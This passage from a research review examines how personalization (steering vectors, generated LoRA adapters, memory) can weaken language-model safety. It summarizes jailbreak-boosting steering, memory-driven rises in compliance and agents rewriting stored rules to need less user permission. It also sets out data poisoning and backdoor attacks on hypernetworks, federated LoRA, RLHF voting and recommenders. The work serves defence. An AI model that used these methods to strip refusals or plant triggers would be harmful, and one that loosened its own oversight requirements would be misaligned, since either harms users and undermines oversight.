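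The overlap predicts the effect very well in every model but the smallest, although each comparison uses only nine vectors. Removing the overlap reduced the effect by no more than a quarter, but the effect should have nearly disappeared if overlap with this one direction were the only cause. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers restore the removed part. Either way, a vector with no overlap at the layer where the system adds it could still be unsafe.

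Xiong and colleagues tested steering that a developer might use to improve a product. They computed one vector to make the model more compliant, using 100 harmless instructions paired with agreeing and refusing replies. They computed another to make it answer in JSON, a standard data format. They then sent three open models the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench.

The compliance vector raised the success rate of plain harmful requests on Llama-3-8B from 2 to 38.5 percent. This isn't very surprising, since the researchers made that vector by reversing a refusal vector. The JSON vector is better evidence about innocent directions, because it steers only formatting and still raised the rate on Llama-2-7B from 0 to 11.5 percent. Steering also helped three automated jailbreak programs that rewrite a request until the model complies. The table gives their success rates on Llama-2-7B.

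| Jailbreak program | Harmful requests | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

The increases for CoP are too large to be due to chance, but those for PAIR and TAP could be, because 10 and 20 percent of 50 requests are only five and ten successes. A small rise, such as from 25 to 30 percent, would exceed the usual margin of error only with about 600 requests per condition, assuming each condition had its own set of requests. Feng and colleagues also ran adversarial safety benchmarks on models steered towards personality traits, and gaps of a few points between traits should also exceed the margin of error before they are treated as real.

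Xiong and colleagues found that steering changes the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of a reply, where a model usually starts either refusing or helping. A model that starts helping tends to continue. They also plotted the activations for harmful requests in two dimensions and found that steering moved about 60 percent of them across the line separating harmful requests from harmless ones. The plot is weaker evidence because t-SNE, the method used to make it, distorts distances.

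In both studies, the researchers chose the vectors, and the jailbreak programs could only send prompts, which didn't affect the steering. The results therefore show that ordinary-looking vectors can make a model unsafe, which is half of premise 3, but not that a user's history can produce such a vector in Fints or the 1,000 Personas assistant. The evaluations of Fints cover writing and tool use, and those of the assistant cover timing and how well it understands preferences. The strengths aren't comparable. Du and colleagues recommend searching between 0.05 and 0.8, but even a low strength can make a large change if the vector is long.

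Some evidence bears on premise 5, that steering does more harm than a prompt. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including HyperSteer, on two Gemma models. They measured how strongly each method produced a target behaviour and its side effects on fluency, ability, refusal, bias and truthfulness. No activation steering method produced the behaviour more strongly than prompting without also having worse side effects overall. Side effects generally grew with steering strength. But the overall measure of side effects combines loss of safety with ordinary loss of quality, and the target behaviours weren't chosen to be harmful, so the study doesn't directly estimate what an attacker would gain by moving text from the prompt into a vector.

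### Choosing five strengths or a whole vector

An attacker has much less freedom when the history sets only a few strengths. In PERSONA, every intervention combines fixed vectors, each with a strength between −2 and 2. If none of those vectors overlapped with anything that affects refusal, no history could make the model unsafe through steering.

Small overlaps can add up, though. Suppose that a system has five fixed vectors of length 1, at right angles to each other, with components along the refusal direction of −0.30, 0.20, 0.10, −0.10 and 0.05. The earlier model starts with a component of 4 and refuses at 3 or above. Pushing the worst single trait to its harmful extreme lowers the component by 2 × 0.30, to 3.4, and the model still refuses. If the attacker can push all five strengths to their harmful extremes, the component falls by 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, which leaves 2.5, and the model complies,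 a failure that a developer would miss by testing one trait at a time.

The combined vector in that example has a length of about 4.5. An attacker who could choose any vector of that length would point it directly opposite the refusal direction and lower the refusal component by 4.5 instead of 1.5. Fixed vectors therefore prevent two-thirds of the possible reduction in this case, and they leave so few combinations that a developer can search them for unsafe ones.

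The attacker also has to get the system to predict the right strengths. A history that makes someone seem extremely careless and extremely nervous might produce the right strengths for those two traits, but a history written to show all five harmful extremes may not lead the system to predict them all. Some vectors also have little effect even at full strength. Feng and colleagues found that the "careless" vector raised the expression of that trait from 2.8 to 96.2 on a 100-point scale at strength 2, while the "self-interested" vector raised its trait only from 7.7 to 20.8. They attribute this resistance to safety training, but a model that won't act selfishly might still answer a harmful request.

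The 1,000 Personas assistant also has five strengths, but user feedback sets the directions too. Limiting only the strengths therefore gives less protection, because the directions can vary in length. In Fints, the developer fixes the strengths, and an attacker can produce any direction that comes from differences between real activations.

HyperSteer could in principle give an attacker the most freedom, since the hypernetwork sets every number in the vector. Its training may keep it from producing vectors that point strongly against refusal, but the loss has no term that penalizes them. Its best version is also harder to check than a fixed vector, because it computes a new vector for each request. A profile that produces safe vectors for questions about cooking could produce an unsafe one when the user asks about weapons.

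## Unsafe variants from histories that look harmless

An attacker may not need to optimize a history or put anything harmful in it. Language models sometimes refuse less after reading ordinary facts about a user, and fine-tuning on ordinary data can also weaken refusals. If generators behave the same way, a filter that looks for harmful text would miss these histories, and some users would get unsafe variants without anyone attacking them. The evidence comes from assistants that put memories in the prompt and from models fine-tuned on fixed datasets, and nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with a generator.

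### Ordinary memories and harmful requests

A request for a tutorial on starting a fire that spreads quickly sounds like arson, but an assistant that remembers the user is about to go hiking may assume the question is about campfires and answer it. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) calls this "intent legitimation" because true, harmless memories lead the model to assume an innocent purpose. For one simulated user, adding memories raised the attack success rate on a standard set of harmful requests from 1.4 to 5.8 percent.

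The benchmark PS-Bench gives ten fictional users long histories of everyday conversation about work, hobbies and plans. It then sends 750 harmful requests in eight categories, including self-harm, abuse and financial crime. Five memory systems store the conversations, and each adds three retrieved memories to the prompt. The baseline uses the same prompt without information about the user. An automatic judge counts an answer as harmful if it accepts the request and gives details that someone could act on. The judge agreed with human annotators on 96.3 percent of a sample of 160 answers.

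| Model | No memory | Memory system with the lowest rate | Memory system with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% (A-Mem) | 29.3% (MemU) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% (Mem0) | 29.7% (A-Mem) |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% (Mem0) | 24.9% (MemU) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% (Mem0) | 22.2% (A-Mem) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% (Mem0) | 30.9% (LDAgent) |

Every memory system raised every model's average attack success rate, by 3.7 to 21.9 percentage points, or 15.8 to 243.7 percent in relative terms. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest relative increase, partly because it complied with only 9 percent of the requests without memory.

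Mem0, which stores fairly abstract memories, had the lowest rate on four of the five models. Systems that keep detailed records of past episodes, such as A-Mem and MemOS, generally had higher rates. GPT-4o was an exception and had a lower rate under A-Mem than under Mem0. The systems also differ in how they retrieve memories, so the level of detail may not be the only cause.

A summary may not protect a generator, even though these results might suggest it would. When Guo and colleagues added an explicit profile of the user to the retrieved memories, the attack success rate with GPT-4o-mini rose from 28.7 to 35.4 percent under MemOS and from 28.1 to 33.6 percent under LDAgent. Profile-to-PEFT also combines a summary with a few retrieved entries, although it turns them into an adapter.

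The topic of the memories also mattered. The researchers added harmless conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble or loneliness, to some histories. Attack success rose mainly for harmful requests on related subjects and stayed level or fell for others. A user who wanted help with a particular kind of harm could therefore improve their chances by talking about a related but innocent subject for a while, without running any search or writing anything a filter would block.

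Memories raised compliance even more when the harmful requests fit the user's life. The team generated 1,986 such requests from the users' histories. Without memories, Qwen3-235B complied with 11.4 percent of them, about the same as with ordinary requests. With MemOS, it complied with 29.3 percent. The rate was 40.8 percent for a user who had lost people close to her and relied on the assistant emotionally, and 15.9 percent for a user whose conversations were mostly about daily routines.

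Many of the requests in PS-Bench are fairly mild, such as a question about the best way to get someone fired, so the higher rates don't show that memories lead models to give the most dangerous kinds of help. A mistaken belief about the user's intent also may not explain the whole increase. Memories moved Qwen3-8B's activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones, which supports that explanation. A reminder not to use personal information to justify unsafe requests lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate under MemOS from 28.7 to 19.6 percent, below its rate without memory. But such a strongly worded reminder might have made the model more cautious even without memories.

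### Routine chats that change what an agent stores

The conversations in PS-Bench are fixed, but a real assistant keeps adding to its memory and can turn a passing remark into a risky standing rule, even without an attacker. If a user says "just send it" about one email, the assistant might record that it no longer needs to ask before sending any email. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) call this unintended long-term state poisoning in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*.

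They tested OpenClaw agents running on four models. Their benchmark has 350 conversations, covering seven scenarios, five kinds of assistance and two languages, with five versions of each conversation. One version is a routine chat of 24 turns. Each of the other four adds one planted instruction to the same chat, for example in a tool's output or a note from a web page.

After each conversation, the researchers compared the agent's stored files with the originals and calculated a Harm Score. For every file that changed, a set of rules gives the new text three ratings from 0 to 3. They cover weaker requirements for the user's permission (A), wider use of tools (T) and more action without supervision (U). The file's score is

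weight × (A + T + U) / 3,

and the Harm Score is the sum over all changed files. The weight is 3 for long-term memory and core instructions, 2 for files about the agent's identity and the user, and 1 for short-term notes. If a change to long-term memory gets ratings of 2, 1 and 0, it adds 3 points.

| Model | Routine chats | Average of the four versions with a planted instruction | Highest of those four |
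|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.40 | 4.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.54 | 5.96 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 6.36 | 7.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 4.46 | 4.96 |

By this measure, routine chats did about as much damage as chats with a planted instruction. For two of the models, they did slightly more damage than the average. A filter that caught every planted instruction would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved.

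However, GPT-5.4 wrote these chats, so they aren't a random sample of what people say to their assistants. One of the seven scenarios is about wearing down the agent's habit of asking for confirmation, and it had the highest scores on three of the four models. When Xu and colleagues built 50 routine chats from real conversations with chatbots, the scores were lower but still well above zero. The Harm Score rates what the agent wrote down, not what it later did. When seven annotators reviewed 40 edits, the score caught 87 percent of those that most annotators considered risky, but it often flagged edits they considered minor.

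A company could easily feed such files to a generator, since they already contain a condensed record of the user. Profile-to-PEFT's summarizer does a similar job and might make the same mistake, because it is instructed to look for behavioural tendencies. A single impatient remark could become a general preference in the summary and then influence the adapter. The three risks that Xu and colleagues measured matter most for agents that can act, whereas Profile-to-PEFT was tested only on writing and classification.

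### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning is closer to what a generator does, because both change what the model computes without adding text to the prompt. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples for less than $0.20, and it then followed nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples that had no explicitly toxic content but taught the model to put obedience first also made both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 follow harmful instructions. Fine-tuning on popular datasets of ordinary instructions, such as Alpaca and Dolly, weakened the models' safety too, but less.

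Fine-tuning on harmless data can still make newer models less safe. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 138 versions of eight chat models, fine-tuned using five harmless datasets. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7 percent of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and with 34 to 59 percent after LoRA training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, Dolly or a set of coding instructions.

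The effect on refusals depended heavily on the kind of data. The researchers trained LoRA adapters for seven of the models with three random seeds each, which gave 21 adapters per dataset. Training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 adapters, on Dolly in 18, and on coding instructions in 15. Medical exam questions weakened refusals in none, and mathematics problems did so only in the three OLMo-2-13B adapters. The medical and mathematics datasets each teach a narrow task, while the other three consist of varied requests with helpful answers.

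The public data used to train Profile-to-PEFT mostly resemble the narrow kind, with tasks such as tagging films and writing headlines. A company that trained a generator on its users' conversations with an assistant would be using data much more like Alpaca. All the variants might then refuse less, whatever their users' histories contained.

A few hundred examples can be enough to start weakening a model's refusals. In the runs that ended with weaker refusals, harmful compliance typically rose by 22 points over 200 training steps, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 steps, which used 200 examples. An attacker might also do better by choosing the examples carefully. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes examples that pair ordinary answers with harmless requests a model wrongly tends to refuse. It examines when learning from these examples also makes the model comply with harmful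 requests.

The fine-tuned models still represented harmful requests differently from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each original model's activations, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the classifiers still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. But at the last token before the answer, the gap between the two groups had shrunk to a median of 38 percent of its original size in the models with weaker refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise argues that fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts the step that turns recognition of harm into refusal. A generated adapter could therefore make a model unsafe without removing its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

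### When narrow training changes the whole model

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers have called emergent misalignment since 2025. In one replication, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. A good filter might catch bad financial advice, but the data described in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025) would be harder to filter, because individually harmless biographical facts together lead a fine-tuned model to adopt a harmful persona.

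Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that this spread follows a fairly regular pattern. They trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. If p is the rate on the training subject and q the rate on another, then approximately

Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p),

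where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50 percent of the time would give unsafe repair advice 31 percent of the time. At 84 percent for medicine, the rate for repairs would be 50 percent.

For each pair of subjects, models of different families and sizes fell near the same line, with some exceptions. Changing the LoRA rank barely altered the slope, so an adapter's small size is no reason to expect narrow effects. Training only three late layers spread unsafe advice less than training only three early ones (slopes of 0.37 and 0.63 from medicine to home repairs), but Profile-to-PEFT and Doc-to-LoRA both change layers throughout the model. Sycophancy spread even more easily, appearing about as often on new subjects as on the training subject. That could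 help an outsider who wants an assistant to agree too readily with its user.

The context in which a model learns a behaviour also affects how widely the behaviour spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models under different system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Behaviour learned under a prompt that kept the model close to its usual helpful persona tended to appear under other prompts too, while behaviour learned under an unusual persona tended to stay confined to it. The correlation between a persona's distance from the usual one and how closely the behaviour stayed confined to it was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. By this account, bad behaviour learned from a history of ordinary conversations with an assistant would be more likely to spread, which makes such histories a concern.

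### A harmless profile of a harmful character

Suppose someone writes a history from small details about a notorious dictator, such as his place of birth, favourite composer, diet and breed of dog. No entry mentions violence or politics, so a filter that checks one entry at a time passes them all. But the details reveal far more together than any one does alone. If each were true of one person in five, independently of the others, 12 of them together would fit only about one person in 244 million.

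Fine-tuning on such a history might produce a harmful persona, because adopting the persona makes all the details easier to predict at once. A generator could have a similar effect only if every earlier step preserved the combination of details.

In Profile-to-PEFT, the summarizer would probably lose the combination of details that points to the dictator. A summary of general tendencies might mention classical music, dogs and a vegetarian diet, which describes millions of people, and the two retrieved entries would restore only a couple of details. The summarizer might instead name the dictator, but then a filter on the summary could catch it. A trait that ran through dozens of mild anecdotes, such as contempt for other people, would be more likely to survive summarization than biographical details, but the summary would probably state it clearly enough for a filter to find.

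The encoder then turns the text into one vector. Such encoders represent a text's general meaning, and it's unclear how much they would retain about who the details fit. Tan and colleagues tried five encoders, including the base model itself, and accuracy on the dissimilar test users ranged only from 0.557 to 0.581. But accuracy on film tags wouldn't show whether an encoder had identified a dictator. In Google's system for phones, Augenstein and colleagues train the encoder along with the rest of the generator, so training pushes it to keep only what helps imitate ordinary users.

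Even if the vector did identify the character, the hypernetwork would probably treat the character like any other user who likes dogs and opera, because few of its training users are likely to resemble dictators.

Doc-to-LoRA has a better chance of preserving the combination. It has no summarizer, and its generator takes as input the base model's activations, which may already encode who the person is. But it processes long texts in chunks, so an attacker would want all the details in one chunk. Otherwise the adapted model would have to combine them when it answered, which it may be able to do to some extent. On questions that require combining several facts from long documents, Charakorn and colleagues found that Doc-to-LoRA scored about 86 percent as high as the base model did with the documents in its prompt.

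A model can recognize that a user resembles a dictator without acting like one itself. If Doc-to-LoRA works as intended, the adapted model behaves as though it had read the user's history, and it should still answer as an assistant. Profile-to-PEFT is more likely to make the model take on the user's character, because it trains the model to write as the user would, using text the user wrote later as the target. A cruel person's profile could in principle lead to cruel text.

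### Do the fine-tuning results apply to generators?

These results apply directly to systems such as OPPU, which fine-tunes an adapter on each user's history. A generator doesn't train on the history it receives, and its own training doesn't teach it to reproduce the effects of fine-tuning, so how much the results carry over depends on what the generator learned to do.

The fine-tuning results are most relevant to the training of Profile-to-PEFT's generator, which could weaken refusals in every variant. A developer could test for this by training one generator on narrow tasks and another on assistant conversations, then comparing refusals in the variants each produces from ordinary histories.

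Whether a particular history makes the model less safe depends on patterns among the training users. If people with a certain kind of history later wrote more hostile or compliant text, the generator could learn the connection and apply it to anyone with a similar history. Without such a pattern, there is little reason to expect a harmless biography to produce a harmful persona. The generator takes no training steps on the biography, so no optimization drives it toward a single character who fits all the details. An unfamiliar combination of details could still produce a strange adapter by accident.

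PS-Bench is a better guide to Doc-to-LoRA than fine-tuning results are, because the generator learns to imitate a model with the history in its prompt. If harmless memories raise that model's attack success rate from 12 to 23 percent, a perfect imitation would also have a rate of 23 percent. The adapter would carry the whole history into every conversation, whereas the memory systems in PS-Bench retrieved only three memories per request. That might spread the effect to more requests or dilute it. But an accurate imitation should adopt the dictator's persona only if the base model does so with the biography in its prompt.

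One experiment could test both predictions. Researchers would write, say, 50 histories that each describe a harmful character through harmless details. For comparison, they would shuffle the details among the histories, so that the same entries remained but no history described a single character. They would then use each history in four ways with the same base model: as text in the prompt, as fine-tuning data for an adapter, as input to Profile-to-PEFT, and as input to Doc-to-LoRA. They would give each resulting model the same harmful requests, along with open-ended questions that might bring out a harmful persona.

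If only the unshuffled histories caused harm, the combination of details would be responsible, and checking entries one at a time would not be enough. If the same histories did the most damage through fine-tuning and through Profile-to-PEFT, fine-tuning results would help predict which histories are dangerous with that generator. Doc-to-LoRA should instead give the same result for each history as putting that history in the prompt. If its adapters caused harm with histories that were safe in the prompt, the generator itself would be introducing the danger.

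## Poisoning the data that trains the generator

Unlike a crafted history, training-time poisoning can affect every user's variant, and its effects last until the company retrains the generator.

If a poisoned generator made every variant unsafe, ordinary testing would probably reveal it. Attackers therefore usually plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears. *ConfGuard* (2025) distinguishes triggers that the attacker supplies from common words that users type without knowing they are triggers. Common words suit an attacker who wants to spread misinformation, because the victims activate the backdoor themselves.

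### HNTroj, an attack on a shared hypernetwork

The closest experiment on a generator comes from federated learning, where the participants are called clients. In one personalized version, the server holds a hypernetwork h with weights φ and a descriptor v_i for each client, which is a list of numbers learned during training. It generates client i's whole model as θ_i = h(v_i, φ). Each round of training has three steps:

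1. The server generates models for a few randomly chosen clients and sends them out.
2. Each client trains its model on its own data and returns the change in the weights.
3. The server adjusts φ so that the hypernetwork's next output for each of these clients moves in the direction the client returned.

Because all clients share φ, an update from one of them also affects the models that the others receive.

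The simplest attack is for compromised clients to add a trigger to some of their images, label these images with the attacker's chosen class and train as usual. But the compromised clients have different data and start from different models, so their updates don't pull the hypernetwork in a consistent direction. Lai, Phan and colleagues (2022), in *How to Backdoor HyperNetwork in Personalized Federated Learning?*, solved this problem with an attack called HNTroj. The attacker trains one backdoored model X in advance, and every compromised client returns

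Δ = ψ(X − θ_c),

where θ_c is the model it has just received and ψ is a random number between 0 and 1.

All the compromised clients now pull towards the same model, X, in every round, so the attacker needs fewer of them. Honest clients probably do little to counteract this, because training on clean images doesn't correct how the model responds to the trigger. X is also fairly accurate on ordinary images, so the server doesn't see a sudden drop in accuracy. The random ψ makes it hard for the server to work out X from the updates.

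Lai and colleagues tested HNTroj on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Each of the 100 clients had images from two classes, and the trigger was a slight warping that people can barely see. The table gives the average success rate across clients on CIFAR-10 without any defence.

| Compromised clients out of 100 | Poisoned images only | HNTroj |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.58% | 43.92% |
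| 5 | 17.87% | 64.00% |
| 10 | 29.90% | 70.38% |
| 15 | 41.53% | 73.45% |
| 20 | 50.57% | 75.70% |

A single client using HNTroj did more damage than 15 clients with poisoned images. The attack lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about six points, but a server that had never trained a clean version would have nothing to compare that accuracy with.

Standard defences look for unusual updates, which is harder here because each client starts from a different model and even honest updates vary a lot. Lai and colleagues adapted two defences, one of which discards the largest and smallest updates to φ. It helped when few clients were compromised, but with 15 or 20 compromised clients the attack still succeeded 52 to 71 percent of the time. Strong trimming also lowered accuracy from about 80 percent to between 62 and 68 percent.

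The other defence limits the size of each client's update and adds random noise. With ten compromised clients, the best setting reduced the success rate to 12.88 percent but also lowered accuracy by about 13 points, while a weak setting left the success rate at 71.74 percent. Average success rates also understate the harm to some clients. Even with this defence and only one compromised client, the backdoor worked more than 40 percent of the time on ten honest clients' CIFAR-10 models and on 22 clients' Fashion-MNIST models.

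HNTroj shows that poisoning a hypernetwork can put the same backdoor in the models it generates for many clients. However, those models were small image classifiers, the trigger was in the image, and the attack was meant to work regardless of a client's descriptor. HNTroj therefore doesn't show that something in a user's history could activate a backdoor.

### Could clients attack a LoRA generator this way?

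Researchers have begun to train LoRA generators in a similar way. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (Gupta, Shanker and Sethi, 2026) describes a system for image models in which each client passes statistics about its data through a shared hypernetwork to get an initial LoRA adapter. The client trains this adapter further and uploads the resulting A and B matrices.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that uploading the two matrices separately can create a new weakness. In the federated LoRA systems they attacked, the server never checks the product of A and B, although the product determines the change to the model. Suppose A and B are single numbers, and honest clients submit either 1 and 1 or −1 and −1, so the product is always 1. If an attacker submits 1 and −1, each number matches one that honest clients submit, but the product is −1. The server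 in Gupta and colleagues' system computes the products, so it could check them.

Google's generator for phones might be better protected. Augenstein and colleagues say it could be trained in production with a newer kind of federated learning, which moves the computation from phones to a secure enclave on a server. If the enclave computed all the updates, a malicious user could still supply bad data but could no longer return an invented update, which HNTroj requires. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, this restriction would have reduced the attackers' success rate with five compromised clients from 64 to 18 percent.

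### When personalization removes a backdoor

*DCInject* (2026) presents an attack on personalized federated learning. Giving everyone a different model might seem to limit the damage from a poisoned one, and according to the paper, researchers believed that personalization was a natural defence.

In many personalized systems, clients receive a shared model and fine-tune it on their own data. Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lurking in the shadows* that fine-tuning on clean data can make the model forget a backdoor, the learned connection between a trigger and the attacker's chosen output. Their attack avoids this by adjusting the trigger during training until learning the backdoor changes the model in nearly the same direction as learning the ordinary task. The attack worked against ten personalization methods and six defences.

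Other systems share most of the model but let each client keep a private final layer, the classifier. Simple backdoors fail because they rely on the attacker's own classifier, which honest clients don't have. *BapFL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that this protection is fragile. Its attack uses triggered images to train only the shared layers, not the attacker's classifier. It also adds random noise to that classifier during training so that the trigger works with many different classifiers. The attack succeeded 94.21 percent of the time on handwritten digits, 80.93 percent on clothing and 58.89 percent on CIFAR-10.

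Personalization therefore helps mainly when a user's clean data change the model after the shared training and the attacker hasn't planned for that. Profile-to-PEFT has no such step. Lyu and colleagues make a similar point about the system HNTroj attacks, which they compare to ordinary federated learning with one shared model. The clients in Gupta and colleagues' system do train their generated adapters further, which might weaken a simple backdoor.

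Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. *FedGraph* (2026) describes the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning of language models as underexplored.

### Changing a model by voting

An attacker may not need to send updates if the company trains on feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied users who can only write prompts and vote on the answers. Such a user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the false one whenever it appears. The randomness matters because the user can't upvote a statement the model never produces, and upvoting one it always produces teaches it little.

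The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, an open model, and 2,000 training examples, 200 of them poisoned. On two-choice questions, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal 65 percent of the time, up from 5 percent. In open-ended programming tasks, it wrote code with a particular security flaw 60 percent of the time.

Adding ordinary feedback didn't prevent the attack. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose false financial news 73 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent before the attack.

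False facts were much harder to plant in open-ended answers. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the model stated the false facts only 16 percent of the time. The effect was also much weaker with DPO, another common training method. Insecure code may have been easier because the model already knew how to write it, so the attack only had to make the model write it more often. Complying with a harmful request might be similar, but Hillel and colleagues didn't test that.

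People whose histories train Profile-to-PEFT would have more control than these voters, because they write the text that the adapted model learns to predict. When Hillel and colleagues put false answers directly into the training data, the model chose them 97 percent of the time and gave them in 93 percent of open-ended responses.

### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Honest users' data sometimes makes an attack work instead of diluting it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists made for other users without the German instruction, the new model answered Michael in German 72 percent of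 the time and everyone else in English.

The likely reason is that the poisoned data alone don't show what the German goes with. Every example contains both the number task and the name, and the model attributes the trait to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that the trigger brings out is

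L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly the model resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 0.76, while unrelated data leaves it at 0.03.

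The effect also appeared with a harmful trait, though it was smaller. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks under a system prompt to focus on passing the grading script. When the training set contained only these examples, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 6.7 percent of the time under that prompt. When the cheating examples made up only a fifth of the set and the rest were clean answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7 percent. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate stayed at about 4 percent.

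A generator's training data could easily provide the same contrast, because thousands of users do similar tasks in the same format and only their profiles differ. If a group of fake users shared an unusual feature, the honest users' records could help the generator connect the bad behaviour to that feature. A company that tested the suspicious accounts by training a generator on them alone might find nothing wrong.

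### A trigger in the user's history

Recommender systems provide the closest published example of a backdoor that a user's history activates. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) attacked recommenders that use a small language model to generate the next item from a list of past ones. The attacker adds fake histories to the training data. Each ends with a popular product, which serves as the trigger, followed by the product the attacker wants to promote. After retraining, the system recommends the promoted product to real users who have just interacted with the trigger.

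When fake histories made up 1 percent of the training data for industrial products, placing the promoted product after random items raised its rate of appearing in the top ten by only 0.1 percentage points. Placing the product right after the trigger raised the rate by 43.3 points.

AlignPoison also chooses the items that come before the trigger, by querying the recommender to find popular ones after which it already tends to suggest the trigger. These are the increases in the top-ten rate, in percentage points, when 0.5 percent of the histories were fake.

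| Data | Best of the other attacks | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 22.7 | 36.7 |
| Office products | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Short videos | 11.3 | 23.2 |

Recommendations for other users barely changed. A fraud detector set to flag 1 percent of honest users caught at most 1.2 percent of fake users, which is hardly better than picking accounts at random.

The system outputs a product instead of an adapter, and promoting a metal clamp is different from removing refusals. The trigger also had to be the last item in the history, whereas a profile might summarize hundreds of entries. But the experiment shows that fake users can teach a model to treat a feature of other people's histories as a trigger.

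### A generator that waits for a particular profile

In the combined attack, an attacker trains a generator to produce normal adapters for nearly every profile but unsafe ones for profiles with a chosen feature. The attacker then only has to write that feature into a user's history.

Poisoning the training data would also weaken some of the protection that a generator's design provides. Google's system can only produce weighted sums of 16 fixed matrices, but training determines what those matrices are. A poisoned training set could make one of them unsafe and teach the generator to give it a high weight for a particular profile.

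The feature could be an odd phrase, a plausible phrase or a topic. *LoRA-Patch* (2026), which tests a defence for backdoored adapters, includes attacks that use the last two as triggers. A topic would be more likely than a phrase to survive Profile-to-PEFT's summarizer. The feature could also be common, such as an occupation, so that victims' genuine histories would activate the backdoor.

Such a backdoor would be hard to distinguish from the generator's normal function, which is to change the model according to the user's profile. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) proposes using triggers deliberately, to personalize a model's style or vary its responses by type of user. Compliance2LoRA's generator learned to produce safer or less safe adapters depending on the policies it received, so a generator can learn this kind of rule when its developers train it to.

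As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have demonstrated a profile-triggered backdoor in a LoRA generator. Published work on backdoored adapters mostly covers adapters made by ordinary training. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), a general-purpose language model edits another model's weights to add a backdoor, in one case changing 0.02 percent of them. The model does this because someone tells it to, rather than in response to a feature in a user's profile.

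It is also unclear how much an adapter's small size would hinder planting a backdoor. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) reports that backdoors were noticeably harder to plant with adapters of rank 512 than with larger ones or full fine-tuning. But Clarke and colleagues planted theirs at every rank they tried from 1 to 64.

### Who supplies the training users

The amount of poisoned data in these experiments was often small.

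| Experiment | Poisoned part of the training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | 1 of 100 clients | Backdoor worked 44% of the time |
| Hillel and colleagues | 100 examples added to 10,000 | False choices rose from 34% to 73% |
| Clarke and colleagues | About 500 examples added to 100,000 | Model began to answer Michael in German |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.5% of histories | Top-ten rate rose by 22 to 37 points |

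Other research assumes much stronger attackers. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026), for example, tests federated language models with 20 to 50 percent malicious clients, a share that would be hard to reach on a service with millions of users.

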